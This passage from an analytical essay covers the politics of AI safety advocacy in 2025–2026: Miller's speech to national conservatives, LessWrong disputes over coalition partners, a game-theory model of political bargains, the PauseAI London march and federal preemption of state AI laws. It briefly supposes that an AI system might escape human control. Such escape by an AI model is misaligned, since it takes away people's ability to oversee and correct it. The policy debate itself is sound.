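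Miller began with the risk of extinction. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. The resulting network has more than a trillion numerical connections, which would take a person about 130,000 years to read aloud, and nobody really understands how it works. Miller cited warnings from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI scientist, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He said that most safety experts put the chance of extinction at 20 percent or more, and that his own estimate was well over 50 percent.

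Miller also claimed that people generally give higher estimates the more they know about AI. One reader objected that companies full of knowledgeable people were still building it. Miller then narrowed his claim to people who know more about AI risks and safety. That version is easier to defend but much less informative, because people who already expect a catastrophe are the most likely to spend years studying it.

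Miller spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because he had noticed that many people seem unconcerned by extinction. He said AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who multiply quickly and never assimilate, and said the administration was guarding the country's geographical borders while leaving its digital ones open. He also predicted that young people would come to prefer artificial partners to marriage. He described most of the developers as liberal atheists and said they were building a "sand-god", named after the raw material of silicon chips, to replace the God of Jews and Christians.

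His argument about work has more substance than his other comparisons, which may make conservative listeners dislike AI but give them no reason to think it is dangerous. It would worry a socialist just as much as a conservative. Economists often respond to fears about automation by saying that new technology also creates jobs. Miller replied that a superintelligence could learn each new job faster than a person could retrain for it, so machines would take the new jobs too. Families would then depend on government payments of perhaps $20 trillion a year, funded by taxes on AI companies for as long as the companies were willing to pay them.

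Miller wanted strict laws and treaties to immediately shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide. He also wanted people to call it evil and to shun anyone who tried to build it, branding them "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

Miller expected his audience to ask what would happen if America stopped and China didn't. In an ordinary arms race, each country gains by building the weapon whatever the other does, so both are tempted to cheat on a ban. He argued that superintelligence is different because it would obey neither government. He compared the two countries to racers heading for the same cliff, who would both want to stop once they saw it and would gain nothing by carrying on in secret. He thought it might even be possible to persuade Xi Jinping that a Chinese superintelligence would take power from the Chinese Communist Party.

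Miller's claim that nobody would be tempted to cheat on a ban holds only for governments that are nearly certain superintelligence would end in disaster. Suppose a government accepts the lower of his figures, a 20 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and expects lasting dominance otherwise. It might still build superintelligence, especially if it expected its rival to do so anyway. A ban would therefore still need inspections and penalties, and Miller did call for aggressive enforcement.

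### Miller's case for an alliance

Miller wrote in an introduction to the posted text that he went because national conservatives have influence in Washington, where Republicans then controlled the presidency and Congress. The conference's speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence; Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office; and three Republican senators. About 1,200 people had registered, many of them administration staff.

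The list of speakers is good evidence that the movement has allies in government, but weaker evidence that it influences AI policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, attacked technology companies at the conference, but for censorship that he said had held back science. Sacks was still the president's adviser on AI. On the day of Hawley's speech, Trump dined with technology executives and sat next to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to WORLD.

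Miller also argued that safety advocates could use conservatives to fight the tech right from within the governing party. Sacks and Andreessen had influence with Trump and, in Miller's view, total contempt for AI safety. Conservative broadcasters and intellectuals could reach people who would never listen to a safety group. The moratorium's defeat supports his argument, since Sacks wanted the measure and Hawley and Bannon both opposed it. But conservative opposition to the tech right had limits, as Bovard wanted to keep the technologists in the coalition. When Hawley sided with workers against AI companies at a later gala in Washington, he was careful not to criticise Trump, as American Compass records.

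Finally, Miller thought safety advocates had neglected the right because most of them lean left and some avoid anyone who doesn't. He doubted that Anthropic would hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team, however capable. He offered no evidence about Anthropic's hiring, but the scarcity of conservatives in AE Studio's survey fits his broader complaint. But by September 2025, several safety groups employed experienced Republicans. They had talked mainly to lawmakers and their aides, so Miller's complaint is fairer when applied to the right's intellectuals and religious leaders.

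He had some success in reaching them. He reported good questions from the audience, many conversations over three days and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*. His own account is weak evidence of how well he was received, but the interview at least gave him a second conservative audience.

Miller didn't expect his allies to share his reasons. He wrote that Senator Hawley might not be as attuned to extinction risk as a typical effective altruist, but was at least resisting the industry's lobbyists. Their goals also differed. Hawley said that AI should make workers more productive and serve human beings, and he proposed rules to bring this about, while Miller wanted nobody to build superintelligence at all. They could campaign together for inspections of frontier systems or against another moratorium, but Hawley had not asked for a halt.

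### Eleven grievances

On LessWrong, where readers had seen only excerpts from Nguyen's article, one sceptic asked what issues an alliance would be about. He thought the conservatives wanted protectionism against AI, much as they wanted it against imports and immigrants. A defender of the alliance listed 11 concerns from the article and said that only 2 were protectionist. The sceptic replied that "approximately none" of them were immediately relevant to AI safety.

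The list has twelve lines, but one, about the ways technology destroys family values, appears to be a heading for the next two, addiction and the sexual chatbots of Grok, Musk's AI system. That leaves eleven concerns, which fall into three groups.

| Kind of concern | Concerns on the list |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (3) | Sacrificing children's future to beat China; technology "destroying humanity"; rule by unaccountable Silicon Valley elites |
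| Jobs (2) | Mass unemployment; "UBI-based communism" |
| Culture and religion (6) | Suppression of conservative ideas; addiction to social media and AI; Grok's sexual chatbots; transhumanism; assaults on the Judeo-Christian faith; damage to learning in schools and universities |

The defender's count of two protectionist complaints is correct if protectionism means protecting jobs. The sceptic used the word more broadly, to mean any attempt to limit where people use AI without changing how companies develop it. By that definition, the complaints about addiction, sexual chatbots and classrooms could also count, which would bring the total to about five.

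The sceptic's claim is slightly too strong. Competition with China is a leading argument against slowing AI down, so conservatives who reject that argument could help safety advocates a good deal. Rule by unaccountable elites also matters to anyone who fears that a few companies could use AI to seize power. The sceptic conceded that opposition to the arms race and antitrust action against technology companies could be relevant, but said the left already supported both. The phrase "destroying humanity" is more doubtful. It is Nguyen's wording, and it may refer to spiritual damage, since the same sentence mentions assaults on religion.

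Most of the grievances therefore concern culture and religion, and they are older than the fear of AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who also spoke at the conference, told Nguyen that the right's hostility began with the belief that technology companies were colluding to silence conservatives, which he thought had long been accurate.

Counting complaints can't settle whether an alliance is worthwhile, because it gives a senator's demand the same weight as a passing insult. The list also omits Hawley's call for government inspections, which was perhaps the most useful statement at the conference for safety advocates. Both commenters were arguing from Nguyen's article, which doesn't mention it.

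### How far Miller speaks for the right

The list also contains some of Miller's own words. He accused the industry of wanting mass unemployment and "UBI-based communism", so both concerns about jobs come at least partly from a safety advocate. Nguyen wrote that some speakers thought further AI development would lead to "civilizational suicide", a phrase that also appears in Miller's text, so she may have been quoting him there too.

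Several LessWrong readers objected that Miller's views were weak evidence of what Trump's supporters at large believed, because he already belonged to the safety community. Miller agreed that few people belonged to both groups, but said the more important question was why, and blamed the left's prejudice against conservatives. Even if he is right about the cause, he had learned about extinction risk from the safety community, so his views don't show what other conservatives believe.

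Hawley and Toscano give a better idea of what safety advocates can expect from the movement. Both were hostile to the industry without prompting from Miller, and both cared about work and families. Neither argued, in the passages Nguyen quotes or in Hawley's full text, that an AI system might escape human control. Safety advocates will find people ready to distrust AI companies, but they will have to make the case themselves that AI could cause extinction.

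### The dispute over stigma

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, had expected to like Miller's talk because he wanted safety advocates to address conservatives in terms of conservative values, but he found it "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had listed "Rationalists" with investors and AI developers among those who hoped that superintelligence would be "the new prophet, savior, and god". Rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong, and many of them have spent years warning against superintelligence. Sotala feared that listeners who believed Miller would discount the people who knew most about preventing a catastrophe.

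Miller replied that laws and treaties wouldn't be enough. He called moral stigma "the main lever of social power that we have" and said it should fall on everyone associated with building AGI. He thought technical safety work would not slow the companies down and often helped them look responsible while they continued to race. He believed that many rationalists and effective altruists were naive about this and that the industry was manipulating them.

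Another reader defended the talk by pointing out that some rationalists had worked at AI companies, that many had belittled religion, and that Miller was spreading an idea about extinction that came from the safety community. These points are fair, but they don't answer Sotala. Miller cited safety experts' estimates to show that the danger was real, and later described a community that many such experts belong to as part of a cult. Listeners had no way of knowing that the experts and the supposed cult members were often the same people.

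Miller also said he wanted to keep AI safety from becoming a cause of the left or the right. He would talk to conservatives about marriage and the dignity of work, and to liberals about inequality. Sotala agreed with that approach but thought Miller had instead relied on conservative stereotypes of liberals. He disputed Miller's claim that the big AI companies want users to have their closest relationships with chatbots. He thought this was true only of Musk's company, then added that it was perhaps true of Meta after another reader corrected him. Miller could have made the same point and presented liberals as possible partners by saying that even they worry about people who fall in love with chatbots.

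When texts are online, each audience can also read what a speaker tells the others. Fairness-and-bias advocates can read Miller's attack on "leftist, secular, globalist" values, and are unlikely to feel that he wants their help. Religious conservatives can read his reply to a reader who asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism. Miller wrote that he had been an atheist for decades and now considered himself an agnostic, and that he accepted modest genetic selection but not the replacement of humanity by machines. Yet he had told his audience to treat developers as apostates to "our faith". Miller may be the kind of genuine conservative whom AE Studio wanted safety advocates to send, but some believers may feel that he appealed to their religion without sharing it.

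Stigma could still work as Miller hopes if it discourages talented people from joining AI companies or makes politicians embarrassed to take their money. Its main drawback is that it falls on everyone in those companies alike. Some of them had supported SB 1047, and Anthropic itself had supported SB 53. Calling these people traitors would make it harder for safety advocates to get such help. Ball saw a similar problem for conservatives. He thought they could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was to fight "a sort of religious war".

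## Autumn 2025: the dispute over shared positions, power and trust

A sceptic on LessWrong asked what an alliance with national conservatives would be about. He thought fairness-and-bias advocates were "objectively" the better choice because they agreed with safety advocates on more subjects. The defender of the conservative alliance answered that conservatives had "way more power right now". Some readers argued that allies needn't agree on much, while others warned that Trump's supporters would drop the alliance as soon as he told them to.

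### Counting shared positions

The sceptic listed six things he wanted allies to support: technical safety research; research into which global problems deserve priority; the welfare of AI systems; work on AI's effects on animals; faster work on defensive technologies, such as protection against engineered diseases and cyberattacks; and policies against the "intelligence curse", the prospect that governments will neglect their citizens once machines do most of the work. He expected national conservatives to support none of them. He thought fairness advocates could support three (technical safety, animals and the intelligence curse) and noted that FAccT's 2025 conference had included work on AI and animals. He wasn't sure whether they would support defensive technologies.

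The score of three to nothing depends on who chooses the issues, and the two groups look closer on questions that governments might decide. Congress is unlikely to vote soon on the welfare of AI systems, and one reader replied that none of the six issues mattered much compared with not building AGI. Some conservatives also oppose the arms race and favour antitrust action, the two causes that the sceptic admitted could help.

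| Position | Fairness-and-bias advocates | National conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| More technical research on safety | Some support it | No clear position, though Hawley wants inspections of frontier systems |
| Rejecting an AI arms race with China | Support, by the sceptic's account | Toscano and some others support it |
| Antitrust action against technology companies | Support, by the sceptic's account | Some support it |
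| A treaty limiting the computing power used for AI | No common position | Unlikely, since some want to leave the United Nations |
| A halt to building AGI | No common position, and many think AGI is remote | Miller wants one, but Hawley had not asked for it |

Fairness advocates still come out slightly ahead, but splitting one row into two could change the score even if nobody's opinion changed.

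The answer may be different for someone whose only aim is to stop AGI. Neither group as a whole supports a halt, so the choice depends on which would be easier to persuade, and the conservatives have an advantage there. This is because a Christian who considers AGI an affront to God has a reason to stop it even if its makers could control it perfectly. A fairness advocate who thinks talk of AGI is a sales pitch lacks that reason, though she might support a halt on other grounds.

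The sceptic thought even this argument worked only for people who want a national ban and expect every other country to adopt one too. Those who want an agreement with China to limit computing power would get no help from nationalists, he said. He may be right, but an agreement with China wouldn't have to go through the United Nations, and Miller had told the conference that he wanted treaties. A treaty would also need some Republican votes, because the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend, and neither party holds that many seats.

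### What a tie-breaker is worth

The sceptic also answered the argument from power. He wrote that national conservatives would "only be useful as tie-breakers", since Democrats already opposed the arms race and favoured antitrust action. But a tie-breaker can be the most valuable partner in a legislature, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a bill to require safety tests has 55 certain votes in the Senate and needs 60. A civil rights federation agrees with safety advocates on eight AI issues out of ten and has great influence with 30 senators, all among the 55. A religious group agrees on only two of the ten, but it can bring six senators who would otherwise vote no. The federation's endorsement would leave the bill at 55 votes, while the religious group's would bring it to 61. Even if the religious group demanded an amendment that made the bill a fifth less useful, safety advocates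 would do better to accept it, because the unamended bill wouldn't become law.

With the same numbers, this advantage can quickly disappear. If the religious group brings only four senators, the bill has 59 votes, one short of passing, and the partnership has achieved nothing. If it brings six, but its attacks on the left drive away two of the original 55, the bill again has 59. So the federation's votes are "already counted" only while the federation stays content. If the president vetoes the bill, even 61 votes won't be enough, because an override takes 67 in the Senate.

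The real Senate came close to this situation in June 2025, when Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the two sides to 50 each before senators settled on a 99 to 1 vote. The sceptic accepted that single-issue campaigns like that one were worthwhile, but he objected to building lasting relationships with people who would only occasionally matter. Yet those relationships can make a quick campaign possible. Davis could ask Bannon for an hour of airtime on a Monday morning because Bannon already trusted him.

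He also doubted that national conservatives were powerful enough to break ties. He noted that other Republican factions had beaten them on the bombing of Iran and on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. He added that the movement relies on companies such as Palantir for immigration enforcement, which it cares about more than AI. These are good reasons to doubt its influence over the president, but they apply less to the Senate, where Hawley can vote as he likes whatever the White House decides.

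### Groups that can't leave their party

A group can have many voters and still get little from its party. Frymer (2011) explains this in *Uneasy Alliances* through what he calls electoral capture. A party has captured a group when the group has to stay because the other party doesn't want its votes. The party's leaders can then neglect the group and court undecided voters instead. A group that stays because the party serves it well isn't captured.

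Frymer's main example is African Americans. *Uneasy Alliances* begins with the 1992 election, when Democratic leaders wanted to win back moderate white voters. Their platform that year was the first in almost three decades to contain nothing about redressing racial injustice. Black Democrats who disliked this could hardly threaten to vote Republican. Frymer compares their position with that of the Christian right, which has also been captured.

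Both of the safety advocates' possible partners are vulnerable to this. Democratic leaders could trade away a clause on algorithmic discrimination without much fear that civil rights groups would defect to the Republicans. Republican leaders could ignore national conservatives on AI, because few of them would vote for a Democrat over the issue. National conservatives can respond, however, by defeating disloyal Republicans in primaries. The Bulwark's *Are Black Voters Really Leaving the Democratic Party?* points out that a movement can also capture a party, as the Tea Party did in 2010. Bannon's promise that his audience would support Blackburn suggests he had at least some of this power, but nobody has shown that many Republicans choose primary candidates for their views on AI.

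### Whether conservatives would keep a bargain

The reader most worried about betrayal thought the movement was more loyal to Trump than to any principle. If Trump decided AI was good, "suddenly a huge chunk of those allies would evaporate". He also thought many complaints at the conference were really about chatbots with the wrong politics. A company could satisfy those critics with a conservative chatbot, and he expected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to provide one if the company's survival depended on it. He would have preferred an alliance with the Catholic Church, which he trusted to be consistent.

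Miller asked how many Trump supporters this reader had talked to about AI safety. The question was fair, because the reader was relying on Nguyen's quotations and on the movement's behaviour over other issues. But conversations couldn't settle the matter either, since people can sincerely fear AI and still defer to the president when he asks them to.

The moratorium fight only partly tested their loyalty. Bannon and Davis attacked the Blackburn-Cruz compromise although Trump had reportedly approved it, and 17 Republican governors opposed a clause in his budget bill. But Trump never endorsed the moratorium in public, so none of them had to defy him openly.

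The worry about a conservative chatbot is less convincing. Of the eleven concerns the defender took from Nguyen's article, such a chatbot would address the suppression of conservative ideas and perhaps parts of the complaints about religion and schools. It would do nothing about mass unemployment, addiction or unaccountable elites. The worried reader described Musk's Grok as an attempt to get away from "woke" AI, yet Grok's sexual chatbots were among the things that angered people at the conference. Rules to protect children would probably appease more conservatives than a change in a chatbot's politics. The worried reader also admitted that companies could appease liberals with politically correct chatbots, which would do just as little for safety.

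### A bargain as a repeated game

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study when people keep promises that nobody can enforce. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so in a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

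Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Let w be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

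w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a safety group and a conservative family group promise to support each other's AI bill in every new Congress. Each group scores 3 if both keep the promise, 5 if it alone breaks it, 1 if both break it and 0 if it alone keeps it. For cooperation to last, the weight each group puts on the future must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If each group values the next Congress at 90 percent of the present one, and there is an 80 percent chance that the partnership will still be possible then, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, so cooperation can last.

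The two worries about conservatives, and the deal that Cruz offered Blackburn, would each change a different number:

- If Trump might turn his supporters towards the AI companies, the partnership is less likely to survive. If the chance falls from 80 to 50 percent, the weight on the future falls to 0.45, which is too low.
- A side deal like the one Cruz offered Blackburn makes defection more profitable. If T rises from 5 to 9, the required weight becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and 0.72 is no longer enough.
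- If a company gives conservatives the chatbot they want, they need the alliance less. Suppose this raises P to 2.5 and leaves R and T alone, because they would have the chatbot with or without the alliance. The required weight rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8.

The last calculation also applies to a partner who never needed much from safety advocates. A small movement with few votes to offer can't punish a defector much by leaving, so it has to bring something else its partner would miss, such as expertise, money or publicity.

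Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two groups that expect betrayal will betray each other however much they care about the future. Each group also needs to be able to tell when the other has defected, which is difficult if a lobbyist can praise a bill in public and undermine it in private. If both groups know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, or therefore in the one before it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a bargain that depends on him has a known end. Safety advocates would take less risk by making agreements with senators and organisations that expect to be around longer.

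### Blocking a clause and building a package

The moratorium's opponents needed much less trust. Each group wanted the clause gone for its own reasons, so helping to keep it would have damaged that group's own cause. The temptation to defect (T) was therefore smaller than the reward for cooperating (R), and there was no prisoner's dilemma. The senators also voted together and in public, and owed each other nothing afterwards. Cruz still tempted Blackburn, but he had only until the vote to do it.

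A package whose parts take effect at different times is much riskier. Suppose a law restricts chatbots for children as soon as the president signs it, but requires tests of frontier models only two years later, after an agency has written the rules. Conservatives who wanted the chatbot rules would get everything they asked for on the first day. For the next two years, AI companies could lobby Congress to postpone the tests, and the conservatives would have to spend time and favours defending something they never cared much about. A delay can help opponents even when no partner breaks the deal. Colorado's legislators postponed their discrimination law and then replaced it before it took effect.

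The partners could reduce the danger by making both parts take effect on the same day, or by suspending the chatbot rules if Congress delays the tests. A later Congress could still change both parts, but it would have to do so openly, so the losing partner would at least have warning.

### How much allies need to agree on

In the LessWrong discussion, the reader who cared most about stopping AGI said that allies "don't have to be allies about everything". He would be happy if conservatives wanted to stop AGI "for whatever reason", and he didn't need them to help with technical safety as long as someone understood it and cared.

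American lobbyists have often worked this way. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996, when groups representing poor people made up for their lack of resources by lobbying with very different partners. They combined what each had to offer and worked together on some issues but not others. One dispute was over the "family cap", a proposal to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Abortion opponents feared it would lead poor women to end pregnancies, and antipoverty groups thought it would punish children. Moderates removed the cap from the Senate's bill in September 1995, but the welfare reform that became law the next year left states free to adopt their own caps.

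The Anti-Saloon League, which a minister founded in Ohio in 1893, had even simpler terms. It supported candidates of either party who would vote against the sale of alcohol, whatever their other views and even if they drank. By 1919 the states had ratified a constitutional ban. The League succeeded partly because it could move Protestant churchgoers' votes away from any politician who disappointed it. Safety advocates have no comparable bloc of voters. The League's method was also less effective at keeping the ban in place than at passing it, since the ban lasted less than 14 years.

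The League resembles what the political scientist Daniel Schlozman calls a pressure group, which works with both parties. He told Engler and Engler, in *How to Take Over a Political Party*, that this makes sense for people who want to change "some sliver of policy". Those who want to change the balance of power should instead become an "anchor" of one party, as unions did among Democrats in the 1930s and the Christian right did among Republicans after the 1970s. An anchor shapes the whole party's goals, and the party is less likely to forget it when the public loses interest.

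Few movements form a lasting alliance with a party. Schlozman's book compares five movements, as he explains in an interview reproduced in *Daniel Schlozman* (Zeringue, 2015). Unions and the Christian right succeeded. The Populists of the 1890s and the antiwar movement of the 1960s failed to make an alliance work, and the abolitionists got inside the Republican Party but couldn't stay there. Parties accept a movement if it offers votes, money or networks that they can't get elsewhere and doesn't upset the rest of the coalition too much. Movements also have to make concessions. The labour movement expelled the Communist-led unions, which contained some of its most dedicated organisers, and the Christian right accepted that economic conservatives would come first.

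A law requiring tests of frontier models could count as a narrow policy change, so safety advocates can reasonably seek it from both parties. A permanent halt to AGI would threaten some of the country's largest companies and probably requires the kind of lasting power that Schlozman describes. Advocates who want a halt have the most to gain from a standing alliance, but they would also find it hardest to join one, because their main demand would alarm the rest of either party.

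### Where a shared demand runs out

The argument that allies needn't agree on everything holds when they have different reasons for the same demand or disagree on unrelated issues, but it is weaker when one demand leads to another. The reader who made this argument admitted that conservatives would eventually have to accept some answer to the intelligence curse, but he expected them to be easier to persuade once AI had visibly changed the world.

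Others on LessWrong argued about whether that was realistic. One thought that if 90 percent of people lost their jobs, even conservatives would support sharing out the income from AI, at least in countries where everyone could still vote. A more pessimistic reader replied that the unemployed would have no leverage by then, because they would have no jobs to strike from and couldn't hope to win a fight against armies of loyal drones. A third pointed out that unemployment wouldn't jump to 90 percent overnight. In the early years nobody would be certain whether AI, immigration or trade was responsible, and people would blame whatever they already disliked.

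That last point matters most for an alliance. Partners who disagree about welfare payments can't postpone the argument if the first large job losses force them to choose between paying displaced workers and banning machines from their jobs. Many safety advocates would soon be arguing against Miller, who had attacked "UBI-based communism", and Hawley, who had proposed reserving jobs for humans. The two sides could still oppose AGI together, but they should expect to quarrel publicly about how to help people in the meantime.

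### Does it help to have both left and right?

Research gives only limited support to some advocates' assumption that an alliance across the political divide impresses politicians simply by being surprising. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied comments that groups signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions whose members were different kinds of organisation, but did not favour those of bipartisan coalitions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Dwidar gave the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association as an example of a bipartisan coalition.

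Her later book, on 1,700 coalitions seeking social, racial and economic justice, reaches a similar conclusion. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, she attributes coalitions' success to having partners with different backgrounds and specialities and to helping members learn and adapt. A safety group might therefore gain more from adding a nurses' union and a computer security association than from one famous conservative.

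But officials who write rules don't have to win Republican primaries, so a senator who fears a challenger may care a good deal that Bannon is on her side even if an agency wouldn't. Public attention could matter too. A study of 50 policy issues, summarised in PoliSciData's *Does Coalition Diversity Always Increase Policy Influence?*, found that diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues and more uniform ones did better on obscure ones. Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence when an issue attracted less attention. The two studies looked at different decisions and measured different things, so they don't contradict each other outright, but together they give little reason to treat diversity as a reliable advantage.

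Standing alliances also pressure their members to agree. In the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive Interest Group Polarization*, Jesse Crosson of Purdue University reports that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own field to please their partisan allies. This makes it harder to form the broader coalitions needed to pass laws. A safety group might have to endorse a position on policing if it allied with the left, or on immigration if it allied with the right. Either endorsement could lose it the support of the next senator it needed. Single-issue campaigns avoid most of this pressure.

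### Separate organisations for separate camps

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests that safety advocates work with both sides through separate organisations, each with its own politics, speciality and allies. A safety group that wants help from unions has to sound protective of jobs and sceptical of technology, but the same language could put off security officials looking for advice after a disaster caused by AI. Leicht also suggests that these organisations disagree with each other in public when they really do disagree.

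He argues that outsiders now see safety groups as all alike. The groups drew on the same few funders and recruited from the same few universities, and they still tend to adopt the same policies. When one makes a mistake, all of them suffer. He thinks this happened with SB 1047, where some groups took a risk and most of the movement shared the blame when it failed. He contrasts this with the climate movement, where Extinction Rebellion's disruptive protests damaged some organisations known mainly for caring about climate, but not others that had a narrower focus.

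A more varied movement could take bigger risks. Leicht thinks that, in hindsight, a safety organisation that supported Trump in 2023 would have been a good bet, and that one group might now ally itself early with workers whom AI could displace. If either bet failed, the other groups could honestly say they had not been involved. Having more varied groups would also ease the quarrel over Miller's speech. A religious organisation could argue against AGI in its own language without seeming to speak for LessWrong, and people who found that language offensive could work with someone else.

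Leicht's claim about SB 1047 is somewhat too pessimistic, since California passed a weaker bill a year later with support from many of the same people and groups. The plan also depends on the organisations being truly independent. Reporters can find out who pays for them, and if the same few donors fund a pro-union group and a pro-Trump group, opponents will call both fronts. Leicht agrees that pretence wouldn't work. He hopes organisations with a clear political home would find their own donors, because partisan causes have many more donors than AI safety does.

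The other difficulty comes when Congress considers a bill. Organisations can oppose a clause for different reasons, but to pass a law they have to accept the same text. If the pro-union group insists on protection for displaced workers and the pro-Trump group has told its supporters that such protection is socialism, one of them will have to give way, though each will have built its reputation on refusing to. The movement would still need people whom both sides trust. Schlozman found the same in parties, where mid-level figures with ties to both the party and the movement did much to join the two.

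### Broad protests and vague demands

Some campaigners instead want everyone to come together in public. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI, which wants an international pause in frontier AI development, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. The march was too small, and took place in too different a political system, to show how an American coalition would fare, but it made safety advocates argue about a question they had mostly discussed in theory.

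Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, had announced the event in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2026). He believed most people in AI safety favour broad protests until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He tried to reassure them by keeping PauseAI's name, sign-up page and demands separate from Pull the Plug's.

This didn't satisfy everyone who came. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026) wrote that he liked AI, except that he believed superintelligence would kill everyone. He heard speakers complain about monopolies and about nuclear power for data centres, and thought the few references to extinction were lost in "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He was willing to protest with PauseAI again, but probably not if it invited another group he disliked. At the discussion after the march, half the people at his table worried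 mainly about extinction. Another table reported that one thing its members could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was for the public and journalists, that more people had come, and that sharing the event had weakened the message only a little. An attendee guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. If so, PauseAI gained a much larger crowd but had to share the microphone with people who wanted to talk about other issues.

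One safety advocate raised a different objection. He thought the movement's main problem was still to explain superintelligence. He wrote that audiences keep picturing a slightly better chatbot, and that talk of present harms encourages this. He would favour a big coalition if safety advocates already had feasible policies and lacked only the votes. But the policies he thought would help were drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the specialised chips that train AI, and politicians wouldn't accept them without understanding the danger. This is a good argument against relying on broad protests to win a halt, but a weaker one against a coalition for safety tests or against a moratorium, because people can support such a coalition without believing in superintelligence.

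Several safety advocates also worried about conflationary alliances, whose members unite around a word they understand differently. The researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in 2023 in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over ten years he had asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness", and he remembered 17 different answers, ranging from introspection to a sense of balance. Most people were surprised to hear the other answers. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable because they never specified what it was. As critics noted, his interviews were informal and he reported them from memory, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence.

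Critch argued that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, and that its members therefore resist clearing it up. He named "safety", "alignment" and "fairness" as other possible cases. "AI safety" could easily become one in Congress. At the same press conference, a conservative could use the term to mean that a chatbot shouldn't flirt with a child, a civil rights lawyer could mean that software shouldn't discriminate against Black applicants, and a safety advocate could mean that a model shouldn't escape human control.

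In the later post *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch says he tries to avoid building alliances on such confusion unless he is willing to acknowledge it openly. The London organisers acknowledged some of it. PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they had different concerns but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". Yet PauseAI wanted an international pause, Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI, and a musician at the march wanted the government to license legitimate uses. A government could grant either of the last two requests without slowing frontier AI.

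## December 2025 to November 2026: the fight over federal preemption

Supporters of the moratorium tried again within five months. In November 2025, Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The coalition that had beaten the moratorium by getting one clause deleted now had a harder job, because the president openly opposed the coalition and, in June 2026, two members of Congress offered safety advocates federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for limits on state laws.

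### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republicans first considered putting a ban on state AI rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed this on November 18, the day Trump called for the ban. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so leaders like to attach unrelated measures to it. But senators can filibuster it, unlike the budget bill, so Republicans would have needed some Democratic votes.

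That same day, a House committee held a hearing on the dangers of chatbots. Kleinman, in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, complained that Republican leaders were pressing for the ban even as members heard what chatbots had done to children. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals had already rejected the idea once. It wanted Congress to set a national minimum and let states go further. Opponents again had only to keep a clause out of somebody else's bill, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the attempt failed.

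Trump argued that "DEI ideology" in AI models, meaning ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion, threatened an industry that was driving the economy. This new argument gave conservatives who had defended state laws in June a reason to see some of those laws as left-wing.

He developed this argument in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. In it, he directed federal agencies to make certain state laws costly to keep. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these instructions:

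- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some of the remaining money in the broadband programme that Cruz had also used as leverage.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could reserve grants for states that passed no such laws or promised not to enforce them.
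- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

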